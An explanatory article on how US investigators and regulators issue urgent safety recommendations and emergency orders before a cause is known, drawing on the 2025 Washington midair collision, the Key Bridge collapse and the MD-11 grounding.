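# Urgent safety recommendations issued before an investigation ends

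## Why do investigators issue safety recommendations before they know the cause?

An urgent safety recommendation is a call for immediate action that accident investigators make while their investigation is still open. In the United States, these recommendations come mainly from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. The NTSB often needs more than a year to determine why an accident happened, and the danger behind it may persist all that time. Regulators and health agencies face the same difficulty and have their own ways of acting on partial findings. Any recommendation, order or guidance that a body issues before the final report is called an interim measure.

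The midair collision near Washington in January 2025 shows how far apart the early advice and the final answer can lie.

- 29 January 2025: an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet, flying as American Airlines flight 5342, collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died, as the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) records.
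- By the end of January: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation and runs its air traffic control, had restricted helicopter traffic over that part of the river, according to the FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*.
- 11 March 2025: the NTSB (2025) released a preliminary report and two urgent recommendations to the FAA. One was to close a stretch of Helicopter Route 4, along the Potomac, whenever airplanes were landing on runway 33 or taking off from runway 15 (the same strip, used in opposite directions). The other was to designate an alternative route.
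- 27 January 2026: the members of the Board met in public to vote on the cause.

The Board issued its recommendations 41 days after the collision and voted on the cause 322 days after that. The FAA's restriction on helicopters was temporary, and the notice in force that March was due to expire on the 31st. If the Board had held its conclusion until the final report, helicopters could have been back on the route for ten months by then, unless the FAA had extended the ban on its own.

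### What an investigation produces, and when

An NTSB investigation begins with notification and a decision to launch, then moves through fact-gathering and analysis to the adoption of a report. The phases overlap. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives the example that investigators may analyze the weather while they are still waiting for log books.

The preliminary report is an early account of the facts, without analysis or a cause. In *Media Resources*, the NTSB warns journalists not to use it to speculate about the cause, because it contains only part of the evidence. That page gives the usual wait for the report as about a month, while the NTSB's *Aviation Accident* page gives two weeks. The international norm for accidents that draw heightened public attention is 30 days, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international federation of airline pilots'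 associations (IFALPA). The preliminary report in the Washington case took 41 days.

The NTSB can issue a safety recommendation at any point in an investigation, though most wait for the final report. The agency issued 131 recommendations in 2025 and marked 14 as urgent, by the count in its *Safety Recommendations*. The Washington recommendations appeared on the same day as the preliminary report, but in a separate document. The preliminary report set out facts. In the ten-page *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington* (2025), the Board drew a conclusion from some of those facts and asked for action.

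The final report adds the full analysis and the probable cause, which is the NTSB's formal conclusion about why the accident happened. The probable cause is rarely just one person's mistake. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigaton into the Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) said that human error in a complex system "isn't a cause; it's a consequence." The probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* accordingly begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach path and its failure to review that route or act on earlier warnings. The helicopter crew, the tower team and the Army come later in the statement.

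### Why the final report takes a year or more

The NTSB aims to finish an investigation in 12 to 24 months, but many countries are slower. In its *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, reports a review of 1,157 fatal accidents to larger aircraft between 1990 and 2016. Of the final reports that became public, 25 per cent did so within one year, 65 per cent within two and 94 per cent within four. These figures exclude accidents that never produced a public report, so they make the overall record look better than it is.

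Testing accounts for part of the delay. In the Washington case, investigators wanted to know what the two crews could have seen at night against the city lights. On 27 and 28 March 2025, more than two weeks after the urgent recommendations, crews flew the accident paths in the same types of aircraft while investigators filmed the view from each aircraft, the tower and the ground. The investigators needed the footage to choose the software that best reproduced the city lights, according to the NTSB's (2026) slides for the board meeting. They also studied night-vision goggles, the lights on both aircraft, the altimeters and the collision-warning equipment. Simulations showed that a newer warning system would have alerted the airplane's crew about 8 seconds earlier than the one they had.

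Analysis takes longer still, and much of it consists of ruling things out. The first 15 findings of the analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) concern matters that did not cause the collision, among them fatigue, weather and mechanical failure. Investigators also ruled out a staff shortage. The tower was below its target staffing level that night, and one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, but enough staff were present for the supervisor to split the two jobs. Combining them did overload the controller, but the remedy for that is different from hiring. One of the final recommendations is that supervisors log every such combination and give a reason for it.

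Investigators also had to treat the radio traffic with care. The March report used preliminary air traffic control data to describe what the controller transmitted, including an instruction to the helicopter to pass behind the jet. For the final analysis, investigators compared these transmissions with the helicopter's own recorder and found that someone aboard had pressed the talk switch for 0.8 seconds, blocking the words "pass behind that."

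Other people then have to read the draft. Under the NTSB's party system, companies and agencies with technical expertise help gather facts, and the FAA is automatically a party to every aviation case. The NTSB does the analysis alone. Under the ICAO procedure, the investigating country sends its draft to the other countries that took part, and they pass it to the operator and the manufacturers. Comments are due within 30 days, or 60 if a country asks for more time, for example to translate the draft. The investigators must work the comments into the text or, if the country that sent them prefers, append them.

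At least in major cases, the last step is a vote by the board members, though an office director can approve a lesser report. According to the NTSB's meeting notice (2026), staff present their analysis topic by topic, and the members question them and then vote on the findings, probable cause and recommendations. The meeting on the Washington collision was also the first time members and staff had met to discuss the draft. The public file for that investigation ran to more than 19,000 pages. The process took 363 days, which was quick compared with the ICAO figures.

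### A hazard finding is not a finding of cause

Investigators spent most of that year working out why these two aircraft collided. The urgent recommendations rested on a narrower question, whether it could happen again. Investigators can make a hazard finding, which states that a danger exists and could recur, without knowing what caused the event. Similarly, an inspector who finds a loose handrail on a stair where someone fell can close the stair that afternoon without knowing whether the person leaned on the rail, tripped or fainted.

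The Board reasoned similarly in March 2025. Helicopters on Route 4 and airplanes landing on runway 33 could be as little as about 75 feet apart vertically, even when both were where the charts put them. The Board concluded that this distance posed "an intolerable risk to aviation safety." It described the investigation as ongoing and stated no cause.

Investigators could recommend a remedy before they knew the cause because the remedy did not depend on it. The helicopter pilots might have mistaken another airplane for flight 5342, their altimeters might have shown the wrong height, or the controller might have had too much to watch. The final report found some truth in each of these explanations. But whether one or all of them were true, keeping helicopters off that stretch of river while the runway was in use would have prevented the collision. When a measure works under every explanation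 still under consideration, learning which one is right adds little to the case for it.

The hazard that prompts a recommendation need not be the cause of the accident. In this case the two largely matched, since the probable cause begins with the placement of the route. But 75 feet of separation would still have been too little if investigators had traced the collision to a failure in the helicopter's flight controls, which they looked for and did not find.

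A hazard finding cannot support a broad program of reform. The Board issued two recommendations in March 2025, about one route and one strip of runway. After establishing the cause, it issued 50 more, which Homendy (2026) reported alongside 75 findings in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*. The later recommendations cover controller training, cockpit warning systems, airline scheduling and the Army's manuals on altimeter error. A measurement of the gap between two flight paths could not have justified changing those manuals.

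### The international rule

Early recommendations can be mandatory under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation. As ICAO's manual restates the rule, the investigating authority "shall recommend," at any stage of the investigation, any preventive action it considers necessary to take promptly. The rule does not mention cause or set a level of evidence. The authority must send the recommendation in a dated letter, and the country that receives it has 90 days to report what it has done or is considering, or why it will do nothing.

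The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) repeats the rule almost word for word, with some additions. Investigators must consult the relevant parties "appropriately" before they make a recommendation, even an urgent one. They may skip outside comment on a report that they publish before the investigation ends, but not on the final report. A recommendation must also never create a presumption of blame or liability. This matters most early on, when investigators have not yet found a cause and readers are likely to infer one from the recommendation.

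National practice is similar. Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit is the most explicit, reserving the right in its *Safety Recommendations* to issue an interim recommendation on a very serious safety issue before determining the probable cause.

### Investigators recommend, regulators order, health agencies advise

Recipients don't have to carry out a safety recommendation. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* tells them, "We can only make recommendations," and the British AAIB's *What is a Safety Recommendation* likewise places no obligation on the addressee. But the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, must reply in writing within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent, under its *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026).

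Investigators can recommend action but not order it, for good reason. They often have to examine the regulator's own conduct, as they did here, and an agency that both made the rules and investigated their failures would be judging itself. EU law therefore requires investigators to be independent of the authorities responsible for certification and air traffic control. But because investigators cannot order action, a hazard finding changes nothing until the recipient (the agency, company or other body to which the recommendation is addressed) acts on it.

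A regulator can act on its own, often before investigators make a recommendation. The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport within days, long before the NTSB recommended anything. It used a notice to pilots because the danger lay in a particular area of airspace. When the danger lies in an aircraft type or part, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to owners and operators. It normally proposes the directive and takes public comment first, but it can skip that step by issuing an emergency airworthiness directive (emergency AD).

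The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, investigates outbreaks and tells people how to respond, mostly through advice rather than orders. During an investigation, it issues interim guidance to clinicians, health departments or the public, and everyone involved expects that guidance to change. In outbreaks, too, a hazard can be clear before its cause is known, so people can stop eating a suspect food before a laboratory has identified the germ in it.

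| | NTSB urgent recommendation | FAA emergency AD | CDC interim guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The members of the Board | The FAA | The CDC |
| Legal force | None; the recipient may decline | Binding as soon as an owner or operator receives it | Advice only |
| Threshold | Action needed to avoid immediate loss, death or injury | An unsafe condition that requires immediate action by owners or operators | A judgment that people need advice before the investigation can settle the matter |
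| Usual speed | Weeks to months after the accident | Hours to days after the FAA identifies the condition | Days to weeks after the outbreak comes to light |
| How it changes or ends | Stays open until the Board votes to close it | A new directive supersedes it | The CDC updates, replaces or withdraws it |

The NTSB's threshold for an urgent recommendation comes from a federal statute, reproduced by CustomsMobile, that bars certain paperwork requirements from delaying one. The NTSB's *Status Definitions*, an older glossary, says recipients should typically carry out an urgent recommendation within a year. The NTSB says recommendations overall usually take several years to close.

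## What can the NTSB recommend before its final report, and do recipients act?

The NTSB can send a recommendation to any organization, public or private. It marks only a few as urgent, and investigators sometimes get the change they want without a formal recommendation. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* counts 356 of these informal changes, which the agency calls safety actions, against 131 recommendations. For example, investigators found that a fishing vessel lost near Karluk, Alaska, had struck a rock missing from the nautical charts. They raised this with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which added the rock. An urgent recommendation is the strongest measure the Board can take before its final report, and the Board uses it when it wants a named recipient to act at once and respond publicly.

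### What makes a recommendation urgent

The members of the Board decide which recommendations are urgent, and their published test has changed slightly. In its 2008 glossary, the NTSB applied the label when a matter needed immediate attention "to avoid imminent loss due to a similar accident." The 2025 annual report has "imminent loss of life" instead. On a strict reading, the new wording excludes the likely loss of an empty ship, which the old wording covered. This may only be loose drafting, since the statute still has the wider phrase "immediate loss, death, or injury." The glossary also allowed about a year for action, but the NTSB's current *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions* states that the agency expects recipients to act immediately.

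None of these versions defines "imminent" or sets a probability, so the members can call a danger urgent because it could strike next week or because it is rare but would kill many people. They used both reasons in March 2025.

For each recommendation, 49 U.S.C. 1117 requires the Board to summarize how it collected and analyzed the relevant evidence from the accident. The Board must also describe any outside studies or experts it relied on, including the benefits and other effects each identified, and give examples of any companies it knows are already doing what it recommends. These requirements may not delay an urgent recommendation, but the Board still gives its reasons, as it did after the Washington collision.

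The second statute, 49 U.S.C. 1135, requires the Transportation Department to reply to a recommendation in writing within 90 days. The Secretary of Transportation may refuse the recommendation but has to give reasons. The deadline does not bind state agencies, transit authorities or manufacturers. When the NTSB (2025) sent urgent recommendations to the owners of 68 bridges, it could only write that it "would appreciate a response within 30 days."

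The number of urgent recommendations varies widely from year to year. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2024* gives four, out of more than 130 recommendations. In 2025 there were 14 out of 131, so the share rose from about 3 per cent to 11 per cent. At least ten of the 14 came from four investigations: four from the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore, three from fires on Philadelphia commuter trains, two from the Washington collision and one from a business jet accident in Arizona. One complicated accident can double an annual total this small, so the increase doesn't show that transport became more dangerous or that the Board lowered its threshold for urgency.

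### The Washington recommendations, step by step

The Board adopted its urgent report on the Washington collision, AIR-25-01, on 7 March 2025 and published it four days later. The report's argument has four steps, and readers can check each one without knowing what caused the collision.

Pilots landing on runway 33 follow a 3-degree descent path, which four lights near the runway help them hold. Helicopters on Route 4 could fly at up to 200 feet above sea level. The NTSB drew a cross-section of the airspace from the runway to the east bank of the Potomac and placed both aircraft where the charts allowed them to be. It found that a helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shoreline would be 75 feet below an airplane on the correct descent path.

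Even that small gap depended on precise flying. The route had only the instruction "via east bank of Potomac River," and the chart showed no limit on how far to either side pilots could stray. A helicopter farther over the water would be closer to the runway, where landing airplanes are lower. The gap also shrank if the airplane sank slightly below its path.

The risk from a narrow gap depends on how often airplanes and helicopters come near each other, so investigators reviewed 944,179 commercial arrivals and departures at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. They found 15,214 occasions when an airplane and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically, about 13 a day, or one for every 62 flights. In 85 cases, roughly two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart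 vertically.

These counts cover the whole airport, so they show that helicopters and airliners often came close to each other there, but not how many of the encounters happened where Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33. The argument about that spot depends on the geometry of the route and the approach.

Investigators also had records that combined voluntary safety reports with FAA data from 2011 to 2024. At least once a month, an airliner's collision avoidance system had issued an instruction to climb or descend because of a helicopter. In more than half of these cases the helicopter may have been above the route's height limit, and two-thirds happened at night. The true number of dangerous encounters was probably higher, because the system does not issue these instructions to an airplane that has descended below 900 feet. The January collision happened at about 300 feet.

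In the third step, the Board judged this risk intolerable. Its report did not estimate the chance of a collision, compare it with a published limit, or state how many close encounters would have been tolerable. The Board could reach its conclusion without these figures because the margin was so small and the encounters were so frequent, but in a less clear case this reasoning would be much easier to dispute.

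Finally, the Board chose a remedy and looked for side effects. Runway 15 handled about 5 per cent of the airport's departures and runway 33 about 4 per cent of its arrivals, so if the FAA closed the nearby stretch of Route 4 only while those runways were in use, closures would be rare. But a closure would block a corridor that the police, the Coast Guard and flights supporting the continuity of government rely on. Controllers might have to hold helicopters north or south of the airport until the runway was clear, which would add to their workload and create a new risk. The Board therefore issued a second urgent recommendation, asking the FAA to designate another route for use during closures. Medical flights did not need one because controllers already give them priority.

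A temporary FAA notice of 19 February already kept helicopters away from the river near the airport, from the surface up to 17,999 feet, whichever runway was in use. It made exceptions for lifesaving medical flights, active law enforcement, air defense and presidential transport, and no civilian aircraft could enter the area during those flights. The NTSB asked for a ban that covered less airspace and fewer hours but was permanent.

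The Board did not need to know the probable cause to take any of these steps. It worked from a chart, the angle of a descent path and several years of traffic data, all of which existed before the accident. Its argument did not rely on the radio traffic, which investigators later had to reinterpret. The FAA could therefore have made the same hazard finding years earlier from its own data.

### Why the bridge recommendations took almost a year

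On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge fell into the river, killing six members of a road crew. The NTSB adopted its urgent recommendations on 18 March 2025, 357 days later.

The investigators knew that a large ship can knock down an old bridge, but they had to find out which other bridges were at risk. The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) describes how they drew up the list, starting with a request to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which sent questionnaires to the states.

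| Step | Bridges remaining |
|---|---|
| States identify bridges over waterways that ocean-going ships use | 176 |
| Keep those built before 1996, with at least 80 feet of clearance and with piers in the water | 95 |
| Add bridges owned by the US Army Corps of Engineers that meet the same conditions | 101 |
| Keep those with enough ship traffic to produce a measurable risk | 72 |
| Remove those whose owners had recently assessed the risk and were acting on it | 68 |

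Investigators chose the 1996 cutoff because the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published guidance on ship collisions in 1991, and they assumed that bridges opened before 1996 were probably too far along to have followed it. They used engineering judgment to set the minimum ship traffic at 100 passages a year. The Key Bridge had 3,775 in 2023.

The AASHTO guidance contains a formula for the annual frequency of collapse (AF), which is the probability that a ship will bring the bridge down in a given year:

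AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

N is the number of ships of a given type that pass each year and could hit a given part of the bridge. PA is the probability that such a ship goes off course, and PG is the probability that an off-course ship hits that part. PC is the probability that the impact causes a collapse. PF adjusts the result for anything that shields the bridge, such as an island. Engineers multiply these five terms for each part of the bridge and each type of ship, then add up the results. AASHTO's limit is 0.0001 collapses a year (one in 10,000 years) for a critical or essential bridge and 0.001 for a typical one.

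Investigators calculated a figure of 0.0029 for the Key Bridge, or about one in 340 a year, almost 30 times the limit for a critical bridge. The two piers beside the shipping channel accounted for nearly all of the risk. Maryland's transportation authority, which owned the bridge, had never done the calculation, and neither AASHTO nor the FHWA could require it to for a bridge designed before 1991.

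The Board concluded only that the 30 owners of the other 68 bridges probably did not know whether those bridges were dangerous. In its press release, the NTSB (2025) stressed that the bridges were not certain to collapse. The Board therefore recommended that the owners calculate the risk, tell the NTSB whether it exceeded the limit and, if it did, draw up and carry out a plan to reduce it. It also recommended that the FHWA, the Coast Guard and the Corps of Engineers form a team to help the owners. Asking for a calculation is easy to justify on partial evidence because it does little harm if the bridge turns out to be safe.

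The NTSB announced the probable cause eight months later, on 18 November 2025. A label on a signal wire had kept the wire from seating properly in its terminal, and the loose connection caused the ship's blackout. That finding matters to shipbuilders and ship operators, but it does not affect whether a pier in Louisiana could survive an impact, so the bridge owners did not need to wait for it.

There is a good argument that the list was worth the wait. AASHTO had recommended since 1991 that owners assess their older bridges, and in 33 years that general appeal had not led to an assessment of the Key Bridge. A letter that names a particular bridge is harder to ignore. But the Board could also have made a general appeal in the spring of 2024 and sent the named letters later. That would have given owners most of an extra year for a calculation that many of them found slow.

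Other urgent recommendations from 2025 also came long after the accident, as the dates in the NTSB's annual report show.

| Accident | Danger behind the urgent recommendation | Days from accident to urgent report |
|---|---|---|
| Washington midair collision, 29 January 2025 | Too little space between a helicopter route and a landing path | 37 |
| Commuter train fire, Ridley Park, Pennsylvania, 6 February 2025 | Fire risk in an outdated fleet of railcars | 236 |
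| Learjet crash, Scottsdale, Arizona, 10 February 2025 | A landing gear pin that mechanics could fit wrongly without noticing | 259 |
| Key Bridge collapse, 26 March 2024 | Older bridges with an unknown risk of collapse if a ship hits them | 357 |

An "urgent" recommendation is one the recipient should act on quickly, but the Board may take most of a year to issue one. The train case shows the danger of such a delay. After the first fire, four more broke out in the same Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority fleet, two of them after the authority's first attempts to reduce the risk. Each new fire strengthened the case for an urgent recommendation but was also the kind of event such a recommendation is meant to prevent.

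The Board issued the Washington report quickly because the evidence was already in FAA databases and only one recipient had to act. But the Learjet investigators had to establish that a part could look secure when it was not. For the bridges, the Board needed answers from dozens of state agencies before it knew whom to write to.

### How the Board grades a reply

After a recipient replies, the Board gives the recommendation a status. According to the NTSB's definitions, "Open—Acceptable Response" means that the recipient has planned, but not completed, an action that would comply with the recommendation. "Open—Unacceptable Response" means that the recipient disagrees, has offered an alternative that the Board does not accept, or is moving too slowly.

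The Board can close a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient has carried it out or met the same goal another way. The Board can close it as unacceptable when the Board has no more evidence to offer and thinks further letters would be pointless. If a recipient persuades the Board that a measure would not work or would create new problems, the Board closes the recommendation as "Reconsidered."

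The Board is grading replies to its own advice. An "unacceptable" grade is good evidence that the recipient has not done what the Board wanted, but not that the Board was right to want it.

### The FAA's answers after the Washington collision

The FAA accepted both urgent recommendations within hours of publication, and the NTSB's annual report credits the Secretary of Transportation with acting on them "immediately." However, this was an easy test of the NTSB's influence. The FAA had already issued a notice closing the river to most helicopters, it controlled the route that the NTSB wanted changed, and refusing would have meant defending that route six weeks after 67 people had died beside it.

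The Board has been less satisfied with the FAA's response to the recommendations that followed the final report. In September 2026 it judged the FAA's replies to 11 of 33 unacceptable, as Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*. The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn a crew of nearby traffic. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said it could have alerted the airplane's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The Board wants the FAA to require the equipment, but the FAA had not indicated whether it would.

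The FAA told the Board in its letter that it had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing them in six major ones, and had issued a directive to keep airplanes and helicopters apart. In July its administrator, Bryan Bedford, had told Reuters that the agency could move forward on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. Congress had not settled the matter either. The Senate passed one bill unanimously in December 2025, but in the House it fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority required under a fast-track procedure. In April 2026 the House passed a different bill by 396 votes to 10.

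The two sets of requests are too different to show that the FAA acts on recommendations because they are urgent and stalls on others because they are not. Closing a few miles of helicopter route takes the FAA little effort and has an immediate effect. An equipment mandate requires a new rule, and operators have to buy and install the equipment. The FAA might well have resisted the mandate just as firmly if the Board had marked it urgent in March 2025.

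The NTSB and the FAA have also disagreed before. At the end of 2025, the NTSB listed 60 recommendations to the FAA as open with an unacceptable response, out of 197 across the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard. That year it closed 15 recommendations to the FAA, nine as acceptable and six as unacceptable.

### What the bridge owners did

The bridge recommendations are a better test of compliance, because 30 owners received the same request on the same day and most had no legal duty to answer. The NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses* covers their responses as of 25 November 2025, eight months after the letters went out.

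| Result reported by the owner | Bridges |
|---|---|
| Risk above the AASHTO limit, plan in progress | 14 |
| Risk below the limit | 22 |
| Still calculating | 32 |
| Total | 68 |

In response to the recommendation, owners had assessed the risk for 36 of the 68 bridges and found it above the limit for 14, including the Walt Whitman and Benjamin Franklin bridges in Philadelphia. The NTSB did not check these results, but they suggest that its recommendation was not a false alarm.

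Progress was slow for an urgent recommendation. All seven Texas bridges on the list, six of the seven in California, and all six owned by the Corps of Engineers were still waiting for a result. The Board had also asked the Corps, a federal agency, to help advise the other owners. None of the 14 bridges above the limit had a finished plan. The NTSB's *Bridge Collapses and Other Infrastructure Failures* nevertheless gave the request for calculations the status "Open—Acceptable Response" in December 2025. That status makes sense for owners who were working on the problem, but the public can learn little from it about whether a danger has gone away.

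The Maryland authority that owns the Key Bridge also owns the Chesapeake Bay Bridge, which crosses a waterway with similar ship traffic. In March 2025, more than three decades after the 1991 guidance, the authority still had not assessed the Bay Bridge. "It shouldn't take an urgent safety recommendation to take action," Homendy said, as CBS News reported. The authority replied that it was reviewing the recommendations, and it maintained that the ship's owners alone were to blame for the Baltimore collapse. By November, after eight months of pressure, it had done the calculation and reported that both spans of the Bay Bridge were above the limit.

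### Twelve years for a fuel tank rule

The much older case of TWA flight 800 shows what can happen when an early recommendation calls for new technology. On 17 July 1996 the Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island shortly after leaving New York, killing all 230 people aboard. Investigators found that the nearly empty center fuel tank had exploded after heat from equipment beneath it helped turn the remaining fuel into a flammable vapor. They did not know what had ignited the vapor.

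In December 1996, while that question was still open, the NTSB urged the FAA to stop airliners from flying with explosive vapor in their tanks. In the long run, manufacturers could redesign the aircraft, for example to pump nitrogen into the empty part of the tank so that the vapor could not burn. Until then, airlines could keep the tanks cooler by changing how they loaded and managed fuel. The reasoning, similar to that of the Washington report, was that the source of a spark would not matter if the vapor could not burn.

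The NTSB never identified the ignition source with certainty. In its final report, in August 2000, it named the most likely source as a short circuit outside the tank that sent excess voltage into the tank through the fuel gauge wiring. If the NTSB had waited for proof of the source, it would not have made any recommendations.

The FAA was slow for a different reason. It concentrated first on removing possible sources of ignition, and industry advisers concluded that nitrogen systems would cost too much for the benefit. In March 2001, the center tank of a Thai Airways Boeing 737 exploded on the ground in Bangkok and killed a flight attendant. FAA engineers then developed a simpler and lighter nitrogen system, which made the cost easier to justify. The agency issued its rule on flammable fuel tanks in July 2008, almost twelve years after the TWA Flight 800 accident, and gave airlines several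 more years to modify existing aircraft.

Part of that delay was useful, since the system that airlines eventually installed was not available in 1996. But the temporary changes in fuel handling did not require new technology. When the permanent remedy is years away, an early recommendation has to rely on what the recipient can do in the meantime, and here the FAA left much of the interim risk in place.

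### Do urgent recommendations fare better than ordinary ones?

There appears to be no published comparison of acceptance rates for urgent and ordinary recommendations. The NTSB has reported for decades on how often recipients carry out its advice, but it has divided the figures in other ways. Its *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* (2008), for example, split acceptance rates by mode of transport, government agency and year.

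The overall acceptance rate is high and steady. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts it between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent in every year from 1988 to 2008. The 2025 annual report gives 82 per cent, based on more than 13,000 closed recommendations. Because the figure has barely moved in almost 40 years, it is probably a running total, which one bad year would hardly change. It also leaves out recommendations that are still open, including the 60 on which the NTSB and the FAA disagreed at the end of 2025, so a long delay does not lower the rate until the Board gives up and closes the recommendation.

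The NTSB's recent figures are not enough to calculate how often recipients act on urgent recommendations. Its annual report lists 16 urgent recommendations closed as acceptable in 2025 but doesn't say how many were closed as unacceptable. The NTSB's website lists only three closed as acceptable that year. Both sources count one closure per recipient, so a single recommendation to 30 bridge owners could add up to 30 acceptable closures. This may explain some of the difference, because the annual report attributes only three of its 16 to aviation and rail.

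Someone could make the comparison using the NTSB's public database, which lets users filter recommendations by urgency and status and records when the Board issued and closed each one. The time to closure would probably be more informative than the final grade, because urgent recommendations are supposed to produce fast action. A fair study would also need to compare requests of similar cost. Otherwise, the results might only reflect recipients' preference for closing a route over buying equipment for a fleet.

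Even then, a closed recommendation doesn't always mean people are safer. After a freighter brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida in 1980, the NTSB asked the FHWA to develop standards for protecting bridge piers from ships. According to its bridge report, the NTSB closed that recommendation as acceptable in December 1984, when the FHWA had supplied one study and nearly finished another. The design guidance did not appear until 1991, and it left the assessment of existing bridges to their owners. The recommendation counts as a success in the statistics, but the Key Bridge still had not been assessed when the *Dali* hit it in 2024.

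## How can a regulator ground aircraft or recall software before the cause is known?

On 4 November 2025, the left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing tore off a UPS cargo jet, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11, during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft hit buildings beyond the runway, killing 15 people, 12 of them on the ground. Four days later, the FAA barred every US-registered MD-11 from flying until its operator had inspected it and made any repairs. The FAA stated in the order that the cause was still under investigation.

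The order was an emergency AD, and an airline that ignores one breaks the law every time it flies the aircraft. The owners of the 68 bridges, by contrast, could legally spend eight months on the NTSB's request. The FAA can impose a measure as drastic as an emergency AD on partial evidence because the legal test concerns danger and does not mention cause.

### The two findings

The test is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002). The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds that:

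- an unsafe condition exists in a product (an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance), and
- other products that share its approved design (the "type design") are likely to have the same condition or to develop it.

The rule does not put a number on "likely."

After an accident like the one in Louisville, the FAA can easily find that the aircraft had an unsafe condition. It is harder to find that others of the same design are likely to have it too, because the fault might be peculiar to one aircraft, such as a botched repair. A draft of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* tells staff to deal with a fault of that kind by means other than a directive. Until investigators know the cause, the FAA can't be sure whether the fault is limited to one aircraft.

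In 1979 a DC-10, the model from which the MD-11 was developed, lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Chicago, and 273 people died. Investigators traced this to damage done by the airline's own mechanics when they removed and refitted the engine and pylon together. Inspectors that year also found similar damage on other DC-10s. A similar explanation in Louisville would have pointed to one airline's maintenance rather than the design, but a maintenance error can also put a whole fleet at risk.

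In November 2025, the FAA described the detachment in the first of two notices, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025). It warned that the condition could result in "loss of continued safe flight and landing" and stated that other aircraft of the type were likely to have it. The FAA gave no probability and did not explain how the part had failed. The NTSB's urgent report on the Washington collision, which was not binding, contained far more argument.

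The FAA justified the grounding by the "severity of the unsafe condition," and few failures are more severe than an engine coming off at takeoff. Even a modest chance that other pylons were cracking was therefore a good reason to ground the aircraft and inspect them. The argument would be weaker for a fault that pilots could easily handle.

An airworthiness directive (AD) can require inspections, operating limits or repairs, so an emergency AD does not have to ground aircraft. For example, the emergency AD that the FAA issued for the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 only required changes to the flight manual.

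### Three ways to issue a directive

The FAA usually proposes a rule and takes comments before adopting it, but it also has two faster routes. It chooses between them based on whether action can wait for publication in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules.

| Route | When the FAA uses it | When the public can comment | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, then final rule | There is time to consult | Before the final rule | After publication |
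| Immediately adopted rule | The work cannot wait for comments but can wait for publication | After publication | After publication |
| Emergency AD | Owners or operators must act at once | After publication | On receipt |

As a rough guide, FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* treats a deadline of less than 60 days as too short for prior comment.

Before it issues an emergency AD, the FAA has to find out which products are affected and what owners could do about them, and often only the manufacturer knows. The draft manual allows staff to ask manufacturers and airlines for technical facts, but not to show them a draft of the AD. If the AD does not adequately describe the information staff relied on, they must put a record of it in the public file. Staff can also talk to the NTSB, because the restrictions on private contacts do not cover other parts of the executive branch. The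 FAA is also a party to the NTSB's investigation, so it can learn about evidence well before the preliminary report appears.

### Good cause

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires US agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. An agency may skip these steps if it finds good cause, meaning that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest."

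The most important ground for airworthiness directives is "impracticable." According to the draft manual, consultation is impracticable when safety could suffer in the time it would take. "Unnecessary" covers minor corrections and directives that affect no US-registered aircraft. "Contrary to the public interest" applies when advance warning would defeat the purpose of the rule, as it might with financial controls. The manual says the FAA generally doesn't use this last ground for airworthiness directives, but both MD-11 orders cited it alongside impracticability. It probably added little, since the danger of another engine separation was enough to justify skipping consultation.

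Under the manual, the FAA also cannot claim urgency on the grounds that its own staff were slow or overworked, or set an artificially short deadline to avoid consulting the public. The deadline must also fit the claimed danger, because giving airlines two years to fix a fault would undermine the claim that it was urgent.

A new rule must normally wait at least 30 days before it takes effect, but an agency can waive that period with a second finding of good cause. A good-cause finding also excuses the FAA from analyzing the effect on small businesses. In the MD-11 orders, the FAA counted the aircraft but gave no cost, explaining that it had "no definitive data" on the inspection or repairs. Nobody had yet decided what the repairs would be.

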